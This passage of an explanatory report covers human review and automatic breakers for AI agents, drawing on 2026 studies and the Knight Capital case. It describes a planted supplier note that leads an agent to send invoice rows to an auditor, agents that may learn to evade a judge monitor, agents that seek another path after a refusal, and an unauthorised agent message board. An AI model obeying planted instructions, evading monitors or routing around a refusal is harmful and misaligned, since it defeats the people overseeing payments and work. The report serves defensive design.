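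Anthropic later argued more generally for fixed limits on files, networks and program execution, rather than relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company had to revise its designs after failures, some of which occurred along network routes it had allowed. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not remove the risk.

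The accounts department could apply the same idea by letting its agents prepare payments in a draft ledger with no connection to the bank. The agents could read, match and recalculate without interrupting anyone, and a clerk would approve only the release of the money. But the sandbox would not correct the misread invoice, because writing €124,000 in the draft ledger is an allowed action. Sandboxing can replace requests for permission to access something, but the clerk still has to check the amount.

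### What happened to review at one software company

The best field evidence on review load comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 to double output per engineer with AI. The study measures output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

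Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the type of review also changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Volume tripled, so the number of reviews with comments probably rose even though their share fell by almost half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Most of the extra human work therefore went into silent approvals, which do not show how carefully anyone read the code.

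Waiting times also rose. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered more fully because more changes went through without a human comment.

He et al. found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers accepted stayed roughly stable, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. These measures can miss undiscovered faults, and acceptance rates mean less once review has become more lenient. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see different effects.

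*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI software projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Another person formally reviewed around 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

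Neither Anthropic's sandboxing figure nor He and colleagues' study covers workflows in which agents hand work to one another. Claude Code's prompts go to a developer using the tool, and the pull requests went to reviewers who could read the proposed code directly. The accounts clerk is further from the original error than those developers and reviewers, and could find it harder to judge what she is approving. As payment volumes grow, the manufacturer could watch for silent approvals by recording how often she opens the scan before she signs.

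## How well reviewers catch agents' errors

A clerk who opens a scanned document before signing off may still miss an extra zero. In experiments published in 2026, reviewers caught between 14% and 76% of agents' errors. The rate varied with the kind of error, the information on the screen and the number of requests the reviewer had already handled.

### Experiments with people reviewing agents

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, during which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for,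 such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to approve or deny. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set at the start.

In two other experiments, people judged agents' finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code had a "silent" defect, meaning the code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company whether a web-browsing agent had answered research questions correctly.

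| Experiment | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: one dangerous command among coding prompts | 14% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues: silent defects in code | 39% | Not reported | 10.8 minutes if fixed, 5.8 if missed |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: answers to research questions | 54% | 4% | About 4 minutes |
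| Yan: approval of every action | 60% | 6% | About 8 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues: full history with the consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

These rates come from very different tasks, so the order of the rows doesn't rank the methods. The comparison within Hossain and colleagues' experiment is more useful, and one of their scenarios resembles the accounts department. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

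With only a short description, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The share fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it added the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. A fourth version combined the facts from the log into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Approvals fell to 24%, but this last drop could be due to chance. The adjusted drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. Where a violation depended on links across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the combined statement. The misread invoice also passes through several steps, so a one-sentence summary may not be enough for the clerk.

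A better display can also make people more confident without helping them catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared an ordinary record of the agent's steps with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271 with the old one. But the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the only gain in accuracy was two fewer wrongful rejections. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. In an earlier study by the same team, people often defended a wrong approval by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, as it would for an invoice that had been read, matched and recorded in order.

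Dissanayake and colleagues found similar overconfidence. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, although part of that time went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but there were only seven people in the first group and six in the second. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than others. The fix rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an average can hide a type of error that reviewers almost never notice.

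Anthropic's 14% is the lowest figure and the most precise, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a clerk spending her employer's money. Anthropic also used the result to support its own product, auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but pointed to the 11% that auto mode didn't block and asked for more independent evidence that it resists planted instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which auto mode missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic wrote there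 that auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems.

None of these experiments focused on handoffs between agents. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer, because it tracked errors in a team of a person, a lead agent and several sub-agents. The person detected 12% of the sub-agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. These shares understate what the person could have caught, because an agent sometimes found the error first. The agents mostly diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A clerk might likewise be more useful checking whether the supplier could have delivered €124,000 of goods than reading the trace.

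In Wang and colleagues' study, human review could have reached an estimated 33% of failed runs. Given these results, that figure looks like an upper limit, because it was based on an attentive reviewer.

### Automation bias and vigilance

Psychologists studied these failures in aviation and medicine long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output while discounting evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the clerk approves €124,000 because the agents' entries agree. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the system did not flag, such as a duplicate invoice.

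An influential review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate limited attention. On that account, even a conscientious clerk may check the agents less because other work competes for her attention.

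*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which faulty advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so clinicians who would be wrong in 20% of cases without the software would be wrong in about 25% with the faulty advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The manufacturer should therefore make correcting an amount nearly as quick as approving it.

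*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did the kind of task they do at work. This gives some reason to expect an experienced accounts clerk to do better than Anthropic's paid testers.

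In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth tested vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, by having people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw an unsafe request every second time, so they may have caught more than they would in ordinary work. Similarly, if a good automatic check removes most misread invoices, the clerk may miss a larger share of those that remain because she sees errors so seldom.

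### What approval rates can and cannot show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes the figure as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a careful reviewer should approve nearly everything if nearly every request is sound. The rate depends on three other numbers:

approval rate = (1 − error rate) × (1 − wrong rejection rate) + error rate × (1 − catch rate)

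Suppose 1% of payment requests contain an error. A careful clerk who catches 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of correct requests approves 97.1% of all requests. A clerk who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random approves 97% but catches only 3% of the errors. A manager could not tell the two clerks apart by their approval rates, which are almost identical.

Other evidence from Anthropic better supports its interpretation. In the experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read some requests. But plans are easier to reject on taste, so the gap between 39% and 3% doesn't measure carelessness.

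Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 AI agent users, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

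Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean the user caught an error. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the beginning.

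These figures describe one company's coding tool. Wang and colleagues cite a broader study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Causes of missed errors and their remedies

One remedy for over-trust is to have people decide before they see the system's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice. The clerk could type the total from the scan before the screen shows the agents' €124,000, and software could compare the two figures. This takes longer, so the manufacturer might reserve it for large payments. Explanations are less dependable because they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than solving the task. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and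 visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

The usual remedy for fatigue is to send people fewer requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. But fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful review. Yan let one group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. However, Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. The manufacturer could also move clerks to other work after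 a few dozen approvals, although Anthropic's experiment did not test whether a break restores attention.

More time per item should help rushed reviewers catch errors, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent longer on the defects they fixed, but the study didn't assign them different amounts of time, so the extra time may not be why they fixed them. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias. Disabling the approval button for 30 seconds would slow reviewers down but wouldn't make them read the item. The queue arithmetic for approval points shows how many reviewers are needed to allow more time per item.

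The best-tested remedy is to give reviewers the context they are missing. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding the details, the original restriction and the history cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 33% and added about 22 seconds per request. For the misread invoice, this would mean showing the scan beside the amount. Prompts often lack such evidence. In 31 of the 290 file-damage reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

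Skill loss develops more slowly. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code. A clerk who no longer processes invoices herself may likewise lose her sense of what each supplier normally charges. The obvious remedy is regular manual work. For a similar reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. None of the 2026 experiments tested whether such practice helps reviewers catch more of agents' errors.

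Finally, a reviewer may notice an error and still approve the work because she has no real power to refuse. A clerk will stop rejecting invoices if her manager overrules her every time or judges her by payments per hour. The company has to make her refusal binding on both people and agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. A rejection should therefore block the whole invoice, or the payment agent might resubmit it as two smaller payments. The experiments offer no evidence on this cause because their participants could refuse freely.

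### Planting known errors in the approval queue

The manufacturer can measure its clerks' catch rate by planting errors, as Anthropic did. A tester copies a past invoice, changes one field and sends the copy through the normal approval screen. The payment software must detect the copy by a hidden identifier and block payment even if the clerk approves it. The copy must also stay out of the supplier records, where other agents might use it. Airport security uses a similar method, threat image projection, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

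The planted errors should resemble real ones and cover several types, such as an extra zero, a changed bank account and a duplicate invoice. Using only one type could give a misleading average, as the range from 8% to 75% across programming tasks suggests. A clerk could score well by rejecting everything, so the manufacturer also needs to estimate how often clerks reject invoices wrongly. It can do this by having a second person check a sample of the genuine invoices that clerks rejected.

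Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose clerks catch 14 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, the interval runs from 48% to 85%. That range includes the 60% catch rate assumed in the break-even test for approvals, along with much higher and somewhat lower rates. With 140 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to between 63% and 76%. Even if reviewers catch all 20 of 20 errors, the true miss rate could be up to about 16%.

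The formula treats each planted error as a separate trial. If one clerk handles most of them, the result reflects her performance more than the department's, and the uncertainty about the department is larger than the formula gives.

A reliable estimate also takes time. If 600 items a day need approval and the manufacturer plants three errors a day, collecting 200 results will take 67 working days. Planting more would be faster but would make errors more common, and people probably look harder when they find errors often. At a natural error rate of 0.5%, three planted errors a day already double the number of errors in the queue.

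The tests may improve attention as well as measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round, though practice may explain some of the increase. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If the effect is real, it fades fast, so a few planted errors each day would probably help more than an annual test. The manufacturer should tell clerks about the tests and use the results to improve the screen and the workload before it blames anyone.

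### Article 14 and the dispute over required oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

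These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not list paying supplier invoices, so Article 14 would probably not cover the accounts department. It would matter if the manufacturer also used agents to rank job applicants.

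Critics doubt that a legal duty can make people good at this work. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight they require. He argued that such rules can legitimise a flawed system and shift responsibility from those who chose it to the person who signs. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they had little control over. A clerk who approved the €124,000 with four minutes, no scan and three agreeing entries would be in the same position.

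The experiments also give reason to doubt that knowing the limits of automatic checks is enough for reviewers to catch errors. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants in advance that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality, but participants still missed 61% of the silent defects.

Defenders of human oversight reply that bad design causes these failures. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can be effective if the reviewer has the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the system and the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) accepts that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, but concludes that supervision should reach further into the system while it runs. The rise from 45% to 76% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that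 design matters, although even the best design let through about one unsafe request in four.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Green wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it, but he does not propose removing people from decisions. A planted-error test could supply that evidence. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could meet its wording with a trained reviewer and a stop button and still not know how many errors the reviewer misses.

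## Breakers that halt the work when a limit is crossed

The manufacturer also needs limits that apply even when a clerk misses an error. For example, it limits payments to each supplier to €50,000 a day, so if the clerk signs the €124,000 payment, a breaker in the payment software can still block it.

### Closed, open and half-open

In Michael Nygard's software pattern, a breaker is always in one of three states: closed, open or half-open. A closed breaker lets requests through and counts failures. When the count reaches a limit, the breaker opens and blocks every request. After a set time, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

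This automatic recovery suits a dropped bank connection, which may well be working again ten minutes later. It doesn't suit a suspicious payment, because €124,000 will be just as wrong in ten minutes. The manufacturer therefore needs two kinds of trip. After a minor one, a timer can move the breaker to half-open. After a serious one, only a named person can, and she chooses the trial payments and checks them against the scans. In outline, the payment software would do this:

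```
before sending payment p:
    if OPEN, or if HALF-OPEN and p is not a trial payment:
        hold p and stop
    if today's total for this supplier + p.amount > €50,000:
        hold p, trip(SERIOUS) and stop
    add p.amount to today's total for this supplier
    send p to the bank
    if the bank accepts p:
        failures = 0
        if HALF-OPEN and all trial payments are done: go to CLOSED
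    otherwise:
        failures = failures + 1
        if failures = 5, or if HALF-OPEN: trip(MINOR)

trip(kind):
    if already waiting for a person: change nothing
    go to OPEN
    if MINOR: after 10 minutes, go to HALF-OPEN
    if SERIOUS: cancel any timer and wait for a person
```

The software adds the amount to the total before it contacts the bank, and it has to check the total against the limit and add the amount in a single operation. Otherwise two payments of €30,000 prepared at the same moment could both pass. It also keeps the amount in the total after a bank error, since the payment may have gone through even if the bank's reply was lost. If the payment that tripped the breaker turns out to be for a genuine machinery order, the person who resets the breaker also has to authorise a one-off exception, or the same payment will trip it again.

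A successful trial payment shows that the bank connection works, but it is little evidence that the amount is right. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies on 106 runs that had failed because of faulty messages. Resending lost messages and removing duplicates fixed 67.9% of the runs. Checking the evidence in the message, and fetching it again if it was incomplete or inconsistent, fixed the other 32.1%. The two remedies fixed different runs, so retrying doesn't replace checking the scan.

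### What each signal detects and misses

A breaker needs something to measure. The limits below are invented, and a real company would set its own from past records.

| Signal | Possible limit | What it misses | Likely false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated failure | Five bank errors in a row | A wrong payment that the bank accepts | Errors the agent would have fixed itself |
| Loops | The same call ten times with no change in any record | A loop in which the wording changes each time | An agent checking whether a transfer has cleared |
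| Spending | €50,000 per supplier per day, or €2 of model use per invoice | Small wrong payments | A large genuine order |
| Message volume | Three times the usual number per invoice | A single wrong message | An invoice with many queries |
| Unusual values | Five times the supplier's largest past invoice | €12,400 misread as €1,240 | A customer's first big order from that supplier |
| Denied requests | Three refusals in an hour | A wrong payment the agent is allowed to make | A permission that somebody forgot to update |

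If the supplier's largest past invoice was €15,000, the misread invoice sets off the spending and unusual-value signals. It sets off none of the others, because the request is valid and raises no error.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often failures are silent in this way. They planted message faults and had complete detection records for 8,335 of the runs that then failed. In 20.7% of these, the work continued with no immediate sign of failure. The share depended heavily on the kind of fault. None of the failures was silent when the final evidence never arrived or missed its deadline, but 76.2% were silent when a message arrived in a valid format with some of its content missing. An error counter therefore detects lost messages well but often misses incomplete ones.

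Error counters can also stop work that would have recovered. *MASIF* (2026) classifies errors in single steps by what happened next. Agents corrected 20.3% of these errors on their own and worked around another 14.3%, and an orchestrator intervened in 9.8%. A breaker that opened at the first failed tool call would interrupt many of these repairs, so the one in the pseudocode opens only after five failed calls.

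Loops have more than one cause. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, distinguishes an agent that repeats a step from a conversation that resets to an earlier point, and notes that the two need different fixes. Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) also reported circular dependencies, in which each task waits for another. A breaker can stop all three kinds of loop without removing the cause. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, noticing a loop usually led only to a new plan based on the same false belief.

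Spending on the model can reveal faults that have nothing to do with money. In one test in *LumiMAS* (2025), an attack made an agent's model write in an invalid format that the agent could not read, and both token use and running time rose. But misreading €12,400 as €124,000 would not show up this way, because it uses no more tokens than reading the amount correctly.

Denied requests are the easiest signal to measure precisely, because the software already has a record of what each agent may do. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built detectors for agents that exceeded their permissions or allotted time. The detectors caught 35 of 36 planted faults, typically in about a fifth of a second.

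A judge model could provide a seventh signal based on what the messages mean. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a small model that reads a run as it unfolds and decides at every step whether to continue or raise an alarm. The paper recommends using provenance logs as well, because agents may learn to evade this model, as they may with any monitor used in their training.

### How much to stop

The breaker in the pseudocode stops all payments, but a breaker can also stop one action, one agent, a workflow or every agent in the company. Blocking one payment causes little disruption and is enough if only that invoice is wrong. If copy R-2 of the invoice reader is misreading every invoice from a new template, the manufacturer has to stop R-2. If nobody knows which agent is at fault, the manufacturer may have to stop all the agents in the department. A company-wide halt would also stop agents that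 answer customers, so it makes sense mainly when something the agents share, such as a password or a model, has gone wrong.

Stopping the agent that made the error often comes too late, because other agents have already read its output. Zhan and colleagues compared several scopes for the halt by planting bad data in seven workflows and giving each control a correct alert. They counted a run as clean if no protected outside action based on the bad data happened after the alert.

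| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel all agents (A2A) | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Return to a saved state (LangGraph) | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Airlock keeps a log of which agent has read which output. After an alert, it follows the log forward from the bad output to every agent that used it, directly or through others. Full quarantine pauses those agents and blocks their outside actions. The selective cut looks for the least disruptive set of permissions to withdraw that leaves no route from the bad data to a protected action. It counts only blocks that can take effect before the action happens. At first it may block more than necessary, and it lifts the extra blocks once every site has confirmed and the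 logs have caught up. This typically took about 0.2 seconds in the main tests.

For the misread invoice, full quarantine would freeze the match, the supplier record and the payment that depend on the €124,000, while the agents went on with other invoices. Quarantine this selective requires the kind of provenance log described for handoffs. Without one, the manufacturer would stop either too little of the work or too much.

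Zhan and colleagues also ran a version with language models and real lamps. A group of agents prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar that contained a corrupted booking. With all six model set-ups, the model that read the corrupted booking accepted it in every run that included it. Neither version of Airlock let a wrong command through after the alert. When the corruption started at the top of the group, full quarantine also stopped an assistant from answering users' questions, while the selective cut left it able to answer five out of six correctly.

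The system's own developers produced these results in a test setting. The results measure containment after a correct alert, but finding the error is often harder than containing it. Wrong actions that finished before the alert don't count against any of the controls.

### When the breaker itself fails

A breaker can lose its connection, run out of memory or read an outdated limit. The company has to decide beforehand whether the agents then stop (which engineers call "fail closed") or carry on ("fail open"). The terms are confusing here because an open breaker blocks the work. For payments, stopping is nearly always better, since an invoice due in 30 days can wait an hour. For an agent that adjusts the cooling in a server room, a sudden stop could do more damage than a few minutes without a breaker.

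The choice has to cover slow failures as well as complete ones. When Zhan and colleagues spread 63 agents over as many as 63 sites, Airlock's central controller could not keep up, and at 63 sites its logs fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. The controller was cautious in that it never declared a fault contained and never lifted a block too early. But agents' actions still went ahead before they reached the controller, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. The manufacturer could avoid this by having the payment software refuse any payment unless the breaker has confirmed within the last few seconds that it is closed and up to date.

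*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* notes that approval gates can fail because of programming errors in the workflow around them, and a breaker could fail the same way. A company can test for this by causing faults on purpose. One tool, described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), disturbs messages between agents, calls to models and calls to tools, and records matching traces with and without the fault. It doesn't yet compare the two traces automatically, so a person has to read them.

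### False trips and staged responses

Like the message checks, a breaker stops far more good work than bad when errors are rare. Suppose the manufacturer's agents complete 10,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad. A breaker that detects 90% of bad runs and wrongly trips on 1% of good ones produces

10 × 0.90 = 9 true trips

9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false trips

Only about one in twelve breaker trips is real. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09% for half of the trips to be real.

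Requiring two signals to trip the breaker reduces false trips if the signals are independent. With the same rates for each signal, the breaker would catch 8.1 bad runs a day and trip falsely about once a day. But the spending limit and the unusual-value limit both react to large amounts, so a genuine order for machinery would probably set off both.

How much work a false trip delays depends on what the breaker stops. If each of the 109 trips halted the department for 15 minutes, the halts would add up to 27 hours a day. If each trip held only the payment concerned, a clerk who needed four minutes per payment could review them all in a little over seven hours. At €5 per review, the reviews would cost €545 a day. If she recognised 60% of the nine real errors and each saved €2,000, as assumed earlier for approvals, the saving would be €10,800.

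The manufacturer can therefore match the response to the strength of the evidence.

| Stage | What sets it off | What happens | Who resets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Message volume or model costs well above normal | Payments leave at a tenth of the usual rate | Nobody, if the signal returns to normal |
| Hold payments | One payment exceeds a limit | That payment waits | A clerk with the scan |
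| Halt | Clerks confirm several errors within an hour | All payments stop | The accounts manager |

Slowing payments down limits the damage while somebody investigates. A company that makes 10,000 payments in an eight-hour day sends about 21 a minute. If they average €3,000 and a fault makes all of them wrong, the company sends out €625,000 in the ten minutes a manager might need to respond. At a tenth of the rate, it sends out €62,500.

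The threshold for a halt must be above the ordinary number of errors. If clerks confirm nine errors a day at random times, a threshold of three within the same clock hour would stop the department about four times a week, even when nothing new had gone wrong. A threshold of five would stop it about once a month. A copy of the invoice reader that misread every invoice from a new template would reach five within minutes, provided the clerks reviewed those payments quickly enough.

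The staged breaker in the table replaces the earlier rule that one payment over €50,000 stops everything. That rule is simpler and safer, but makes sense only if such payments are rare. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the strength of monitoring on the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent has. It also warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators. If the breaker trips falsely a hundred times a day, clerks may start resetting it without reading anything after a few weeks.

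### Tests on groups of agents

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into three multi-agent systems. It scored robustness as the share of tasks a system still completed, out of those it completed without faults. Three of the faults resemble what a volume or loop breaker should detect: duplicate messages, messages sent back to their sender, and messages sent to agents that had no use for them. The researchers could test these three only in MetaGPT, a simulated software company, which scored above 93% on each. MetaGPT discards duplicates, detects cycles and gives each agent only the messages meant for its role.

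Fixed rules can evidently handle these faults without a language model. But MetaGPT's rules filter messages and let the work continue, so the result doesn't test halting. The same system did much worse when the fault was in the content. It scored as low as 0% after an instruction to accept other agents' input as true, and at most 13.7% when task instructions were contradictory or vague. Message and error counts could still look normal in these runs.

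Using a stronger model did not reliably solve the problem. In a system where one agent criticises and corrects the others' answers, the instruction to trust all input cut the score to 6% with GPT-5 but only to 71% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly.

*Airlock* is a closer test of a breaker, because it stops agents during a run and counts both the harm prevented and the work lost. All of these experiments used benchmarks, simulations or a laboratory. There appears to be no published field trial of a breaker on a company's communicating agents, and so no report of how often one trips in daily use or how staff react to it.

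### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The stock trading industry has much longer experience with halting automated systems, and one of its best-documented failures happened inside a company. The US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because the software it used to send orders to exchanges was faulty. The regulator, the SEC, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

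A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still had an old function, and the new code reused the setting that switched on that function. The old function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the counter that tracked them. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending more orders to the market for each of them. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Another part of its system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the software sending orders to the market never received that information.

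Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. Something similar happened before the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Zhan and colleagues, monitoring flagged the agents' unauthorised message board, but its significance wasn't apparent and the run continued.

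Once the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool recorded trades only after they had happened, raised no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

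Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team looked for the cause while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in the agency's first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

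Most of this also applies to the accounts department. A limit has to block a payment before it leaves. If the manufacturer's breaker counted only completed payments, it would let the €124,000 go out and stop the next invoice instead. A warning needs a named recipient and an expected response, and the recipient needs permission to halt payments first and look for the cause afterwards.

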